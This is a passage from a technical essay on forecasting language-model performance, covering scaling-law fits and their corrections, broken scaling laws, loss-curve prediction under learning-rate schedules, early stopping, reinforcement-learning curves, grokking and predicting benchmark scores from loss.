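In this example the two errors are similar in size for a forecast one order of magnitude out, but at the far end the error from the floor is several times as large as the other. In a real fit both errors occur together, and Zhao and Ren note that uncertainty about the floor is coupled to uncertainty about the other two constants. To illustrate how errors grow, they calculate a 90% band around a forecast from synthetic pilot runs. The band widens as the forecast extends further, but it assumes that the floor is known and the power law is correct, so a real forecaster would need a wider one.

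Lourie and colleagues measured the effect on real models. They independently estimated the same scaling law several times, each time from 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimated floors varied widely. Their tuned law still extrapolated well to 268 million parameters, which is eight times the largest model in the fit and about 60 times the compute if data grows in proportion. They conclude that comparisons between fitted curves are much more reliable near the data, and that far from it they mostly reflect differences in the estimated floors.

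How the floor is fitted can change which method looks best. In the same paper, Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The versions, called pre-norm and post-norm, differ in where the network rescales its internal values. Pre-norm did better at every scale they could test reliably. When they fitted each version with its own floor, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at larger scales. When they required both curves to have the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Both sets of curves predicted the held-out runs about equally well, so the data hardly distinguished between the two assumptions. They chose pre-norm, partly because it was easier to tune.

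Some methods do overtake others at larger scale, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that many past improvements to language-model training reduced loss more at larger compute. A developer who chooses methods only by their results in pilot runs could reject some of these improvements.

### How a good fit gave the wrong allocation

Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. They saw no sign of their power laws failing at the upper end of the range they tested. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that both should grow roughly as C^0.5.

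With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule calls for a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann's multiplies both by 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule multiplies model size by 155 and data by 6.5, while Hoffmann's multiplies both by 32. So if the two rules agree at some budget, then at a thousand times that budget Kaplan's model is about five times as large as Hoffmann's and is trained on about a fifth as much data.

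Developers followed the earlier rule. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter and Gopher about one. Chinchilla had 20, used nearly the same compute as Gopher, and outperformed it on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

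Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best allocation in three ways:

- They trained each of several model sizes for four different lengths of time and found the lowest loss that any run reached at each amount of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, tried different model sizes within each and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.49.
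- They fitted the five-constant formula to all the final losses and calculated the best size from it. It grew as C^0.46.

The largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute, so its design was also an extrapolation. Unlike Kaplan's rule, the rule behind Chinchilla was tested directly at the new scale before others relied on it.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the earlier error to the learning-rate schedule. Researchers usually lower the learning rate gradually during a run, and the final loss is lowest when this decline ends with the run. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one fixed schedule and also used losses measured partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a properly scheduled short run would have achieved, which made low budgets seem to need smaller models and more data than they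 did. This distortion disappeared at budgets where runs lasted as long as the schedule, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with budget than it does.

Later work pointed to other causes as well. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because this made the curves cleaner. Leaving them out reduces the parameter count of small models by a much larger proportion. By their formula for model size, a network with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 390,000 non-embedding parameters, plus 6.4 million embedding parameters. A network with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters and only 80 million embedding parameters. The larger network is therefore 3,750 times the size of the smaller one when embeddings are excluded, but only about 230 times the size when they are included.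 As a result, the same fall in loss gives an exponent about 1.5 times as large when embeddings are included.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from Pearce and Song, who found that including embeddings raised the fitted exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. Porian and colleagues found that including the output layer, which turns the network's internal values into probabilities for the next token, raised the exponent from 0.072 to 0.152. They also attributed part of the disagreement to how long the learning rate takes to rise at the start of training, and to whether researchers tune the hyperparameters separately for each scale. These choices affect small models most.

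A smaller exponent for model size changes the allocation in a way one can work out from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. At the best split, moving a little compute from data to model size leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

Together with C = 6ND, this makes the best model size grow as C^(β/(α+β)). Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit and estimated the data exponent β at 0.366. With that β, Pearce and Song's two values of α give growth of C^0.73 and C^0.50, almost exactly Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. The match is probably closer than it should be, since the numbers come from different studies, but it shows that a bookkeeping choice could account for most of the difference between the two results.

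### Correcting the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit of the five constants was also wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a published figure by reading model size and compute from the positions of the dots and loss from their colours. They recovered 245 runs and left out five unusual ones. Their best fit differed clearly from the published one:

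| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size constant, A | 406 | 482 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data constant, B | 411 | 2,085 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

The main cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the penalty over all runs instead of adding it up. This made the numbers so small that the optimisation program stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. Rounding made the published version worse, because the paper printed β as 0.28 while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For 100 billion tokens, this difference alone changes the data term by about 13%.

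Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, which was narrow enough that readers should have suspected a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original study had a little over 400. The fitting program had also stopped early on each of the resampled datasets used to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants had barely moved from their starting values. The corrected 80% interval is about 50 times as wide.

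The two fits agree near the data and separate beyond it. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both formulas give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla's size and data, they give 1.92 and 1.97, and their floors differ by 0.12. With Gopher's compute, the optimal model has about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens under the published constants, but 72 billion and 1.3 trillion under the corrected ones. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, in line with their other two methods, which protected them from the error in this one.

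The correction also undoes the rough agreement between the Chinchilla constants and the theory that networks learn discrete quanta of knowledge. If α is 0.348, the theory predicts a β of about 0.26, but the corrected estimate of β is 0.366, with a standard error of 0.02.

The best split of compute between parameters and training tokens is hard to learn from losses because the loss changes little near it. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, a well-proportioned model could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. A curve can therefore predict losses well and still lead to a split that wastes half the compute. Even after the correction, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with the data for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

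Developers now often deliberately exceed the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a ratio of about 1,875 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's. A forecaster who applies the Chinchilla formula to such a model is extrapolating beyond the range of ratios used to fit it, as well as the range of compute.

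### How the investigator's choices change the result

Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed the scaling-law literature in *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*. According to Lourie and colleagues, the three found many results hard to reproduce and considered scaling laws unreliable if they were based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer. Lourie and colleagues think insufficient tuning explains much of this, since their own laws held for models as small as 4 million parameters. In their experiments, tuning separately for each combination of model size and data cut the squared error on the largest models by half, and lowering the learning rate over the course of each run cut it by 98%.

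Leaving out a few data points can also change the fit. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter (all below 0.4), 2% of the total, because the formula fitted them badly. Including those runs raises the data exponent from 0.366 to 0.452 and the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, but moves the recommended ratio only from about 20 to 26 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the model sizes Hoffmann and colleagues reported for the Chinchilla data differ by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but both sets lead to about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer's group then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor left the exponent almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant number of parameters changed the fit much more, because it alters small models by a larger percentage. The smallest model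 has 42 million parameters, and constants of up to about 40 million moved the size exponent between 0.20 and 0.48 and the floor between 1.57 and 1.90.

This is compatible with the finding by Lourie and colleagues that six ways of counting parameters each gave a reasonable scaling law. They judged each law by how well it described the loss, and a law can describe the loss well but still have the wrong exponents for dividing a compute budget, as Kaplan's did.

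### Formulas that allow breaks

All the formulas so far assume that the exponents stay the same at every scale. In 2023, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, which lets the exponent change at one or more points. With one break that makes the curve steeper, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/x₁)^(c₁/f))^(−f)

where y is the loss or error, x is the scale, a is the floor and x₁ is the position of the break. Far below x₁, the last factor is almost one and y − a follows a power law with exponent c₀. Far above x₁, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The number f controls how gradual the change is. Each additional break adds another factor with three more constants.

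*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several quantities at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Its formula also allows performance to get worse and then better, or better and then worse, as happens when the learning rate goes from too low to too high. In a comparison with simpler formulas on points held out from the fit, it extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image-recognition tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the losses from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, its typical error was about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the usual five-constant formula.

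They also tested it on sparse parity, a task where extrapolation seems especially hard. Each input is a string of 40 bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at 4 particular positions is odd or even. The network has to learn which positions matter, out of 91,390 possible sets of four. Knowing three of them doesn't help, because the fourth bit is as likely to reverse the answer as not. Loss and error show no visible improvement for the first few hundred training steps, and then the network learns the rule.

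Caballero and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on this task for different numbers of steps. Each point they plotted was the average of more than 100 runs with different random starting values. Fitted to these averages, their formula accurately predicted performance at scales beyond the fitted points, including some with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many steps. So the long stretch without visible progress contained some information about later performance.

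They then simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if they had averaged an unlimited number of runs. Even then, predicting what lay beyond each break required fitting to points close enough to it. The experiment doesn't establish how close is enough in general or how many runs one needs at a given distance.

The formula shows how quickly a break becomes harder to detect at smaller scales. In an invented example, c₀ is 0.05, c₁ is 0.10 and f is 0.5, so the exponent triples at the break. At ten times the break's scale, the reducible loss is 21% lower than it would have been without the break. At a tenth of the break's scale, it is only 0.05% lower, and at a hundredth, 0.0005%. If single runs vary by 0.5%, it takes 100 runs to average the noise down to the size of the effect at a tenth of the break's scale, and a million runs at a hundredth. A sharper break would have an even smaller effect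 at these scales. A hundred repetitions are feasible for a small network solving a puzzle, but hardly for a billion-parameter pilot run, and the developer doesn't know in advance which scales to examine.

### What a flexible formula still assumes

Using a formula with breaks assumes less about the shape of the curve, but does not necessarily make extrapolation safer. Caballero and colleagues prove that, with enough breaks, their formula can come arbitrarily close to any continuous positive curve over a limited range. In the earlier example of five pilot runs, such a formula could pass through all five losses and then take practically any value at the sixth, so there has to be some other basis for choosing one continuation over the others.

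Part of this comes from the fitting procedure. Caballero and colleagues penalise large exponents and choose the number of breaks by holding out some of the larger observed points. A break with no visible effect on the observed points can't improve the score on them, so the procedure gives no basis for including it. The forecast continues the final power law beyond the last fitted break. Someone who fits an ordinary power law makes the same assumption from an earlier point on the curve.

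The way the formula is written also affects its forecasts. Caballero and colleagues compared theirs with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves, given enough breaks, and the forecasts still differed a great deal. For the loss of a type of recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, the full formula had a typical error of 0.5%, and two of the simpler versions had errors of 2% and 3%. On a set of common-sense questions for the same type of network, one of the simpler versions was typically off by a factor of about 1.3, while another did slightly better than the full formula. Since all of them can represent the same curves, their accuracy depends on which curve each one tends to produce when several fit the data. In Wolpert's terms, the full formula was better aligned with most of these tasks, which is a good reason to prefer it when extrapolating similar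 tasks over similar distances.

A forecaster could explicitly allow for unseen breaks. If breaks occur at random, on average once every five orders of magnitude, the chance of no break in the next two is about 67%. The resulting range of forecasts would reflect the uncertainty better than a single curve, but the forecaster has to estimate the break rate from other scaling curves and assume that the new one will behave like them.

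## Predicting the rest of a training run from its beginning

Predicting the end of a training run from its beginning avoids some of the risks of extrapolating to larger models, because the network, data and training recipe stay the same. But ten thousand losses from one run contain much less information than ten thousand separate runs would, because they share one random starting point and each loss is close to the ones just before it. An unlucky start or a badly chosen setting affects every point on the curve. The rest of the curve also depends on what the developer does next, above all with the learning rate.

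### What a late drop in the learning rate does

A learning-rate schedule sets the learning rate at every step. After a short warm-up, a cosine schedule lowers the rate over the rest of the run, following half a cosine wave. Another common schedule keeps the rate constant and lowers it only in the last 10% to 20% of the steps.

The early part of a loss curve doesn't show whether the developer will later lower the learning rate, which can change the final loss. Suppose two runs are identical for the first four fifths of training, with the same constant learning rate. In both, the loss falls steeply and then declines slowly. One developer then keeps the rate constant, and the slow decline continues. The other lowers the rate to zero, and the loss drops well below its earlier path.

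Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, compare training to going down a slide. Large steps take the network down quickly but also keep it bouncing between the side walls, which raises the loss. Smaller steps reduce the bouncing. They express this in a formula for the loss at step s:

L(s) = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of all the learning rates so far, which roughly measures how far the network's parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has come down. Tissue and colleagues calculate it by summing a running quantity, m, over all steps. At each step, m shrinks by 0.1% and grows by the latest cut in the rate, so most of the benefit of a cut arrives over roughly the next 2,000 steps. They included this delay because the loss in their experiments lagged behind changes in the rate.

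For a model with 594 million parameters and a maximum learning rate of 0.0002, the estimates were L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. With these values, a run held at the maximum rate has a loss of 2.854 at step 16,000 and 2.828 at step 20,000. If the rate instead falls steadily to zero over those last 4,000 steps, the final loss is 2.778, so the decay roughly triples the improvement. For the run with decay, a forecast made at step 16,000 would be 2.7% too high if it repeated the current loss, and 1.8% too high if it extended the power law perfectly but ignored the decay.

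In the formula, S₂ is zero as long as the learning rate is constant, so any value of C fits the recorded losses equally well, and more measurements at that rate would not help. A forecaster has to get C from another run in which the rate came down.

Tissue and colleagues did this by fitting the formula to two runs of 20,000 steps, one with a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted complete loss curves for runs of 60,000 steps with schedules not used in the fit. The average error was about 0.2%. One of these schedules raised and lowered the rate several times, and the formula predicted the resulting waves in the loss, although the rate in the fitted runs never rose after warm-up. However, the constants apply only to one model size, dataset, batch size and maximum learning rate, and the test runs were only three times as long as the fitted ones.

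*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) also adds terms for the learning rate schedule to a power law. It covers schedules in which the rate jumps suddenly or goes back up, and derives the form of the law from assumptions about power-law regularities in the loss surface. Both laws take the schedule as an input, so a forecast is conditional on the developer following the planned schedule.

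### Training curves that collapse onto one another

Training curves from smaller models can also help predict how a larger run will end. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, by Shikai Qiu and colleagues, rescales each curve as

u(x) = (L(x) − L̂) / (L(1) − L̂)

where x is the fraction of the run's compute used so far, L(1) is the final loss and L̂ is the estimated floor. When each model had the best balance of size and data for its compute, the rescaled curves of different sizes fell on top of one another. With a decaying learning rate, the differences between sizes were smaller than those between repeated runs of the same model with different random seeds. The collapse failed when the hyperparameters did not scale properly with model size, so a developer can use it to check a large run while it is still going.

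The scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough explanation. At the best balance, the penalty for limited data is always α/β times the penalty for limited size, however large the model is. If the formula also held partway through a run, the size penalty would stay fixed while the data penalty shrank, and the rescaled curve would be

u(x) = (β + α · x^(−β)) / (α + β)

u no longer depends on model size. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, u is about 1.14 halfway through training, so the reducible loss is still 14% above its final value. This version of u ignores the learning-rate schedule, so in practice a forecaster would estimate u from smaller runs that used the same schedule.

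Solving for the final loss gives L(1) = L̂ + (L(x) − L̂)/u(x). In an invented example with a floor of 1.82 and a loss of 2.00 at the halfway point, the forecast is 1.978. Setting the floor 0.1 too low changes the forecast by only 0.012, much less than it would in a long extrapolation across model sizes. But using the halfway loss as the forecast would be off by only 0.022, so the mistake still removes more than half of the method's advantage over this simplest forecast.

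In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) predict the entire training curve of a model size that nobody has trained. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, in which each model's curve varies around a shared average and the curves of models with the same width are related. The method gives a central forecast and a range, which both depend on the new curve belonging to the same family as the others.

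### Stopping poor runs early

Developers trying out many settings want to abandon poor runs quickly. In 2015, Tobias Domhan, Jost Tobias Springenberg and Frank Hutter published a method that estimates whether a run still has a chance of beating the best one so far. It works as follows:

1. Record the network's accuracy over the first part of training.
2. Assume that the whole curve is a weighted sum of 11 standard growth curves plus random noise.
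3. Draw many combinations of weights and curve parameters at random, with combinations that fit the recorded points better appearing more often.
4. Extend each resulting curve, and count how many of them beat the best accuracy from earlier runs.
5. Stop the run if that share is 5% or less.

Drawing enough combinations is slow. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, replaced this step with LC-PFN, a transformer that they trained on 10 million artificial curves. Each curve was a weighted sum of three types:

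- a power law, c − a · t^(−α);
- a Janoschek curve, u − (u − v) · e^(−κ · t^δ), which can start slowly, speed up and then level off;
- a logarithmic curve, c − a/log(t + 1), which levels off very slowly.

The training curves for LC-PFN came from drawing weights and parameters from stated distributions and discarding any curve that left the range from 0 to 1 or ended no higher than it began. This makes the model's prior over curves unusually explicit, since anyone can generate more curves the same way and look at them. During training, LC-PFN received each curve up to a random point and learned to give probabilities for the rest. A forecast takes less than a tenth of a second, compared with over 100 seconds for the best version of the older method.

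On 20,000 real curves, LC-PFN's forecasts were about as good as the older method's or better. Adriaensen and colleagues then used it to decide when to stop runs on 53 tasks. On 45 of them, it found equally good models two to six times as fast as training every run to the end, and on five others the gain was smaller. It failed on the remaining three, all image-classification tasks from a collection called NAS-Bench-201, where the curves bend one way and then the other in a pattern unlike anything in the prior. A common rule that stops a run after several rounds without improvement also failed there. The prior with 11 growth curves predicted these curves better when only a short part was visible, so narrowing the prior caused part of the problem.

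Early stopping can tolerate fairly large forecasting errors because wrongly abandoning a good run loses only one candidate out of many. Checking after every round worked better on average than checking four times, even though it gave the method more chances to make a mistake. A forecaster may not need a formula. According to Adriaensen and colleagues, leading tuning methods still relied on a rule that keeps whichever runs are currently ahead. This is equivalent to predicting that each run will stay at its last value, and it picks the right run as long as the curves don't cross later.

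One can also learn the prior from real training runs. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network called NeuNeu on 144 language-model runs with 66 benchmark scores each. It takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities the language model assigned to individual words in a sample of text, and predicts the scores over the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped formula linking average loss to each score, even though the formula used the true future losses.

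NeuNeu's advantage varied between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, NeuNeu's error was 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 for LC-PFN and 6.6 for always predicting the average score from the training runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, NeuNeu's error was 5.3 points, and predicting the average gave 7.0. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, LC-PFN did worse than predicting the average. NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time, so it was only slightly overconfident. Hu and colleagues did not list repeating the last observed score as a baseline. That baseline would be harder to beat on benchmarks where scores change little after the first fifth of training.

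### Reinforcement-learning curves

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes answers that earn a reward more likely. Developers now use it after the initial training to improve performance on mathematics and programming. Its curves usually show a score that rises towards a ceiling instead of a loss that falls towards a floor. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the formula

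R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. In one run extended to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), a curve fitted to the earlier part closely predicted the later scores. The test problems were new to the model but of the same kind as those in training.

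Other researchers use a log-linear formula, R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref), in which the score changes by the same amount each time compute doubles. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained one version on mathematics and another on mathematics and programming, and fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps. They then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute of the first 200 steps.

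Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. For the mathematics version on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the fitted S-shaped formula gives a score of 33.6% at 4,200 GPU-hours, close to the end of the fitted range, and the log-linear one gives 34.4%. With twice the compute, they predict 34.9% and 38.3%, and with ten times the compute, they predict 35.9% and 47.5%.

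Neither formula was more accurate in every case. The mathematics version stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The version that also trained on programming levelled off, and the S-shaped curve was closer to its results on the mathematics and planning benchmarks and to its average across all five. Forecasts for individual programming and planning benchmarks were less reliable than those for mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas closely approximate the same process over a short enough range, so a good fit over that range isn't evidence for one formula over the other.

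The fitted ceilings are especially uncertain. For the version also trained on programming, Cheng and colleagues' fits to the same scores on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench gave a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. For the mathematics version, two of the five fitted ceilings were 100% only because the fitting procedure allowed nothing higher.

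### From pretraining loss to reward

A developer may want to know how well reinforcement learning will work before starting it. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could afford many complete runs. They trained models to predict moves in human games (pretraining), then on worked examples, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The reward in their formula is the share of moderately hard puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt:

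R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the reward at a reference amount of compute, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. Shen and colleagues chose a log-linear formula because most of their runs were too short to determine the ceiling of an S-shaped curve. The log-linear formula can hold only over a limited range, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

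They checked the formula by leaving out runs and predicting them from the others:

| What the forecaster knows | Typical error in reward, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's measured pretraining loss | 1.0 |
| Only its size and amount of pretraining data | 1.9 |
| The same, with no runs of the largest size in the fit | 4.8 |

When the pretraining loss is unknown, the forecaster first has to predict it with a formula like Hoffmann's and then feed the result into f. If the errors of the two steps are independent, their squares add up, and the predicted loss contributes about 1.7 points, more than the step from loss to reward. The figure of 1.9 somewhat understates the error, because Shen and colleagues did not refit the loss formula when they left out a single run. They did refit it when they left out a whole model size. With the largest model left out, the error was nearly five times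 what it was with a measured loss, even though that model's 680 million parameters were only 3.4 times as many as those of the largest model in the fit. They treat 4.8 points as the minimum error to expect for models beyond that size.

### Grokking

In some runs, the early part of the curve shows almost no sign of a large improvement to come. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic operations. For division modulo 97, in which whole numbers wrap around at 97 like hours on a clock, the network was trained on half of the table and tested on the rest. It answered nearly all the training examples correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the rest barely improved before step 100,000. That accuracy then rose to nearly 100% by about step one million. Such a jump in test performance, long after training performance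 is almost perfect, is called grokking.

At step 10,000, predicting that test accuracy would stay at its last value would have worked well for the next 90,000 steps and very badly after that. A smooth curve fitted to the same points would have done no better. In sparse parity, averaging over many runs showed that the flat part of the curve contains some information, but a developer with only one run can't average.

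Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a network instead. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113 and worked out how the finished network did it. It represented each number as an angle on a circle, at a handful of frequencies, and used trigonometric identities to add the angles. They then went back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training and calculated two quantities:

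- Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the network's output except the components at those frequencies. It shows how well the circle method works by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only those components. It shows how well the network can do without the circle method, mainly by memorising.

The network had memorised the training examples after about 1,400 passes through them, but its test loss did not fall sharply until after about 9,400. In between, the restricted loss fell and the excluded loss rose, so the network was gradually learning the circle method while its test performance was still poor. The test loss fell sharply when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed what the network had memorised.

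These measures show that a sudden improvement in test performance can follow gradual changes inside the network. But they are seriously limited for forecasting, because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify which frequencies mattered. Someone training another network on modular addition could look for the same kind of structure from the start, but would still have to estimate how long it would take to form. For an ability that no network has learned yet, nobody knows which internal quantities to measure.

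## Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Most people who ask how good a future model will be want to know whether it will answer exam questions correctly or write programs that run, not what its loss will be. Researchers call these downstream tasks. Models with low loss usually score well on them, but predicting a particular score requires a second curve that links loss to score. This second curve has been much less reliable than the first, which predicts loss.

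### Two curves in a row

The usual method first applies a scaling law to predict the large model's loss, then converts that loss into a score with a curve fitted to smaller models. For the conversion, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used an exponential formula:

error = ε − k · e^(−γL)

The error is the share of questions the model gets wrong, L is its loss on general text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. A model with very high loss has an error of about ε. Each time the loss falls by 0.69/γ, the gap between the error and ε doubles.

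Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three text collections called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They then predicted the error rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that together used about a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the size of each miss as a percentage of the true error rate:

| Training text | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | HellaSwag (likely endings) | Average of 17 tasks |
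|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

Meta's Llama 3 team used an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, for the second step. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, adopted it to forecast two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters:

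score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, b + a is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness of the curve. L is the loss on the correct answers to the task's questions instead of on general text.

While the loss is well above L₀, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential, so we can't tell from small models which is right. In an invented example, guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 100%, k is 5 and L₀ is 1.0. At a loss of 1.5, the sigmoid gives 30.7% and the matching exponential gives 31.2%. At a loss of 1.0, they give 62.5% and 100%. Errors in the predicted loss matter most where the curve is steep. An error of 0.02 shifts the sigmoid's score by about 2 points at a loss of 1.0, but by only 0.05 points at a loss of 2.0.

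Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to a "ladder" of 16 small models, then predicted the scores of two large ones. Training the small models took 1% of the compute used for the large ones. On four of eight tasks, including HellaSwag and the MMLU exam, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of their actual scores. Over all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller of the two and 4.2 for the larger. When they skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from model size and data, the average error was over 30 points.

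An accurate final forecast doesn't show that both steps worked. BoolQ is an example, though Bhagia and colleagues left it out of their eight main benchmarks because it was noisy. The predicted loss of the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 11.4%, and the second step was off by 4.3% when given the true loss. The two steps together missed the score by only 1.8% because the errors partly cancelled, which may not happen at the next scale.

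The choice of loss also affects the forecasting error. For ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, using the loss on C4 instead of the task's own loss cut the error for the smaller target from 16.9% to 1.4%. For MMLU, the same change raised the error for the larger target from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer has to choose the loss before the large model exists, but can check in advance how much a small model's loss on each task fluctuates between its last ten saved copies. Tasks with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.82.

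### Why averages are easier to predict

Averaging over tasks lets errors cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks are independent and about equally large, the error of the average is about a quarter of the error on a single task. Averaging also smooths out abrupt improvements if they happen at a different loss for each task. Similarly, in Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta, many sudden gains add up to a smooth loss curve.

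The 0.05% error in the table is partly due to luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the error rose to 10.64%. They could predict the loss of the same large model to within 0.7% without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so the second step needed more compute for pilot runs than the first.

Their selection of tasks also helped. Out of 46 tasks, they averaged the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten percentage points. This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but it leaves out every task on which small models do badly and larger ones might suddenly do well. A good forecast of the average is also of limited use for predicting whether a model will be able to do a particular task.

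### How often a single task scales predictably

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 tasks. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves.
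- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example rising and then falling.
- Noisy: scores improve overall but scatter widely.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relationship to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay low and then rise steeply, so an S-shaped curve describes them better than a line.

The 39% only approximates a success rate for forecasts. A forecaster using a sigmoid might have predicted some of the breakthrough tasks. But fitting a line through points already seen is easier than predicting the next one, so some of the 18 might have failed a real forecasting test. The models were also small by current standards, and many probably did no better than chance on hard tasks.

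Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text for measuring loss can change how training collections compare. Models trained on different collections need a common validation text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Models trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was a collection of computer code. On CoQA, a set of questions about conversations, the RedPajama models looked better with C4 as the validation text, and the C4 models looked better with the code.

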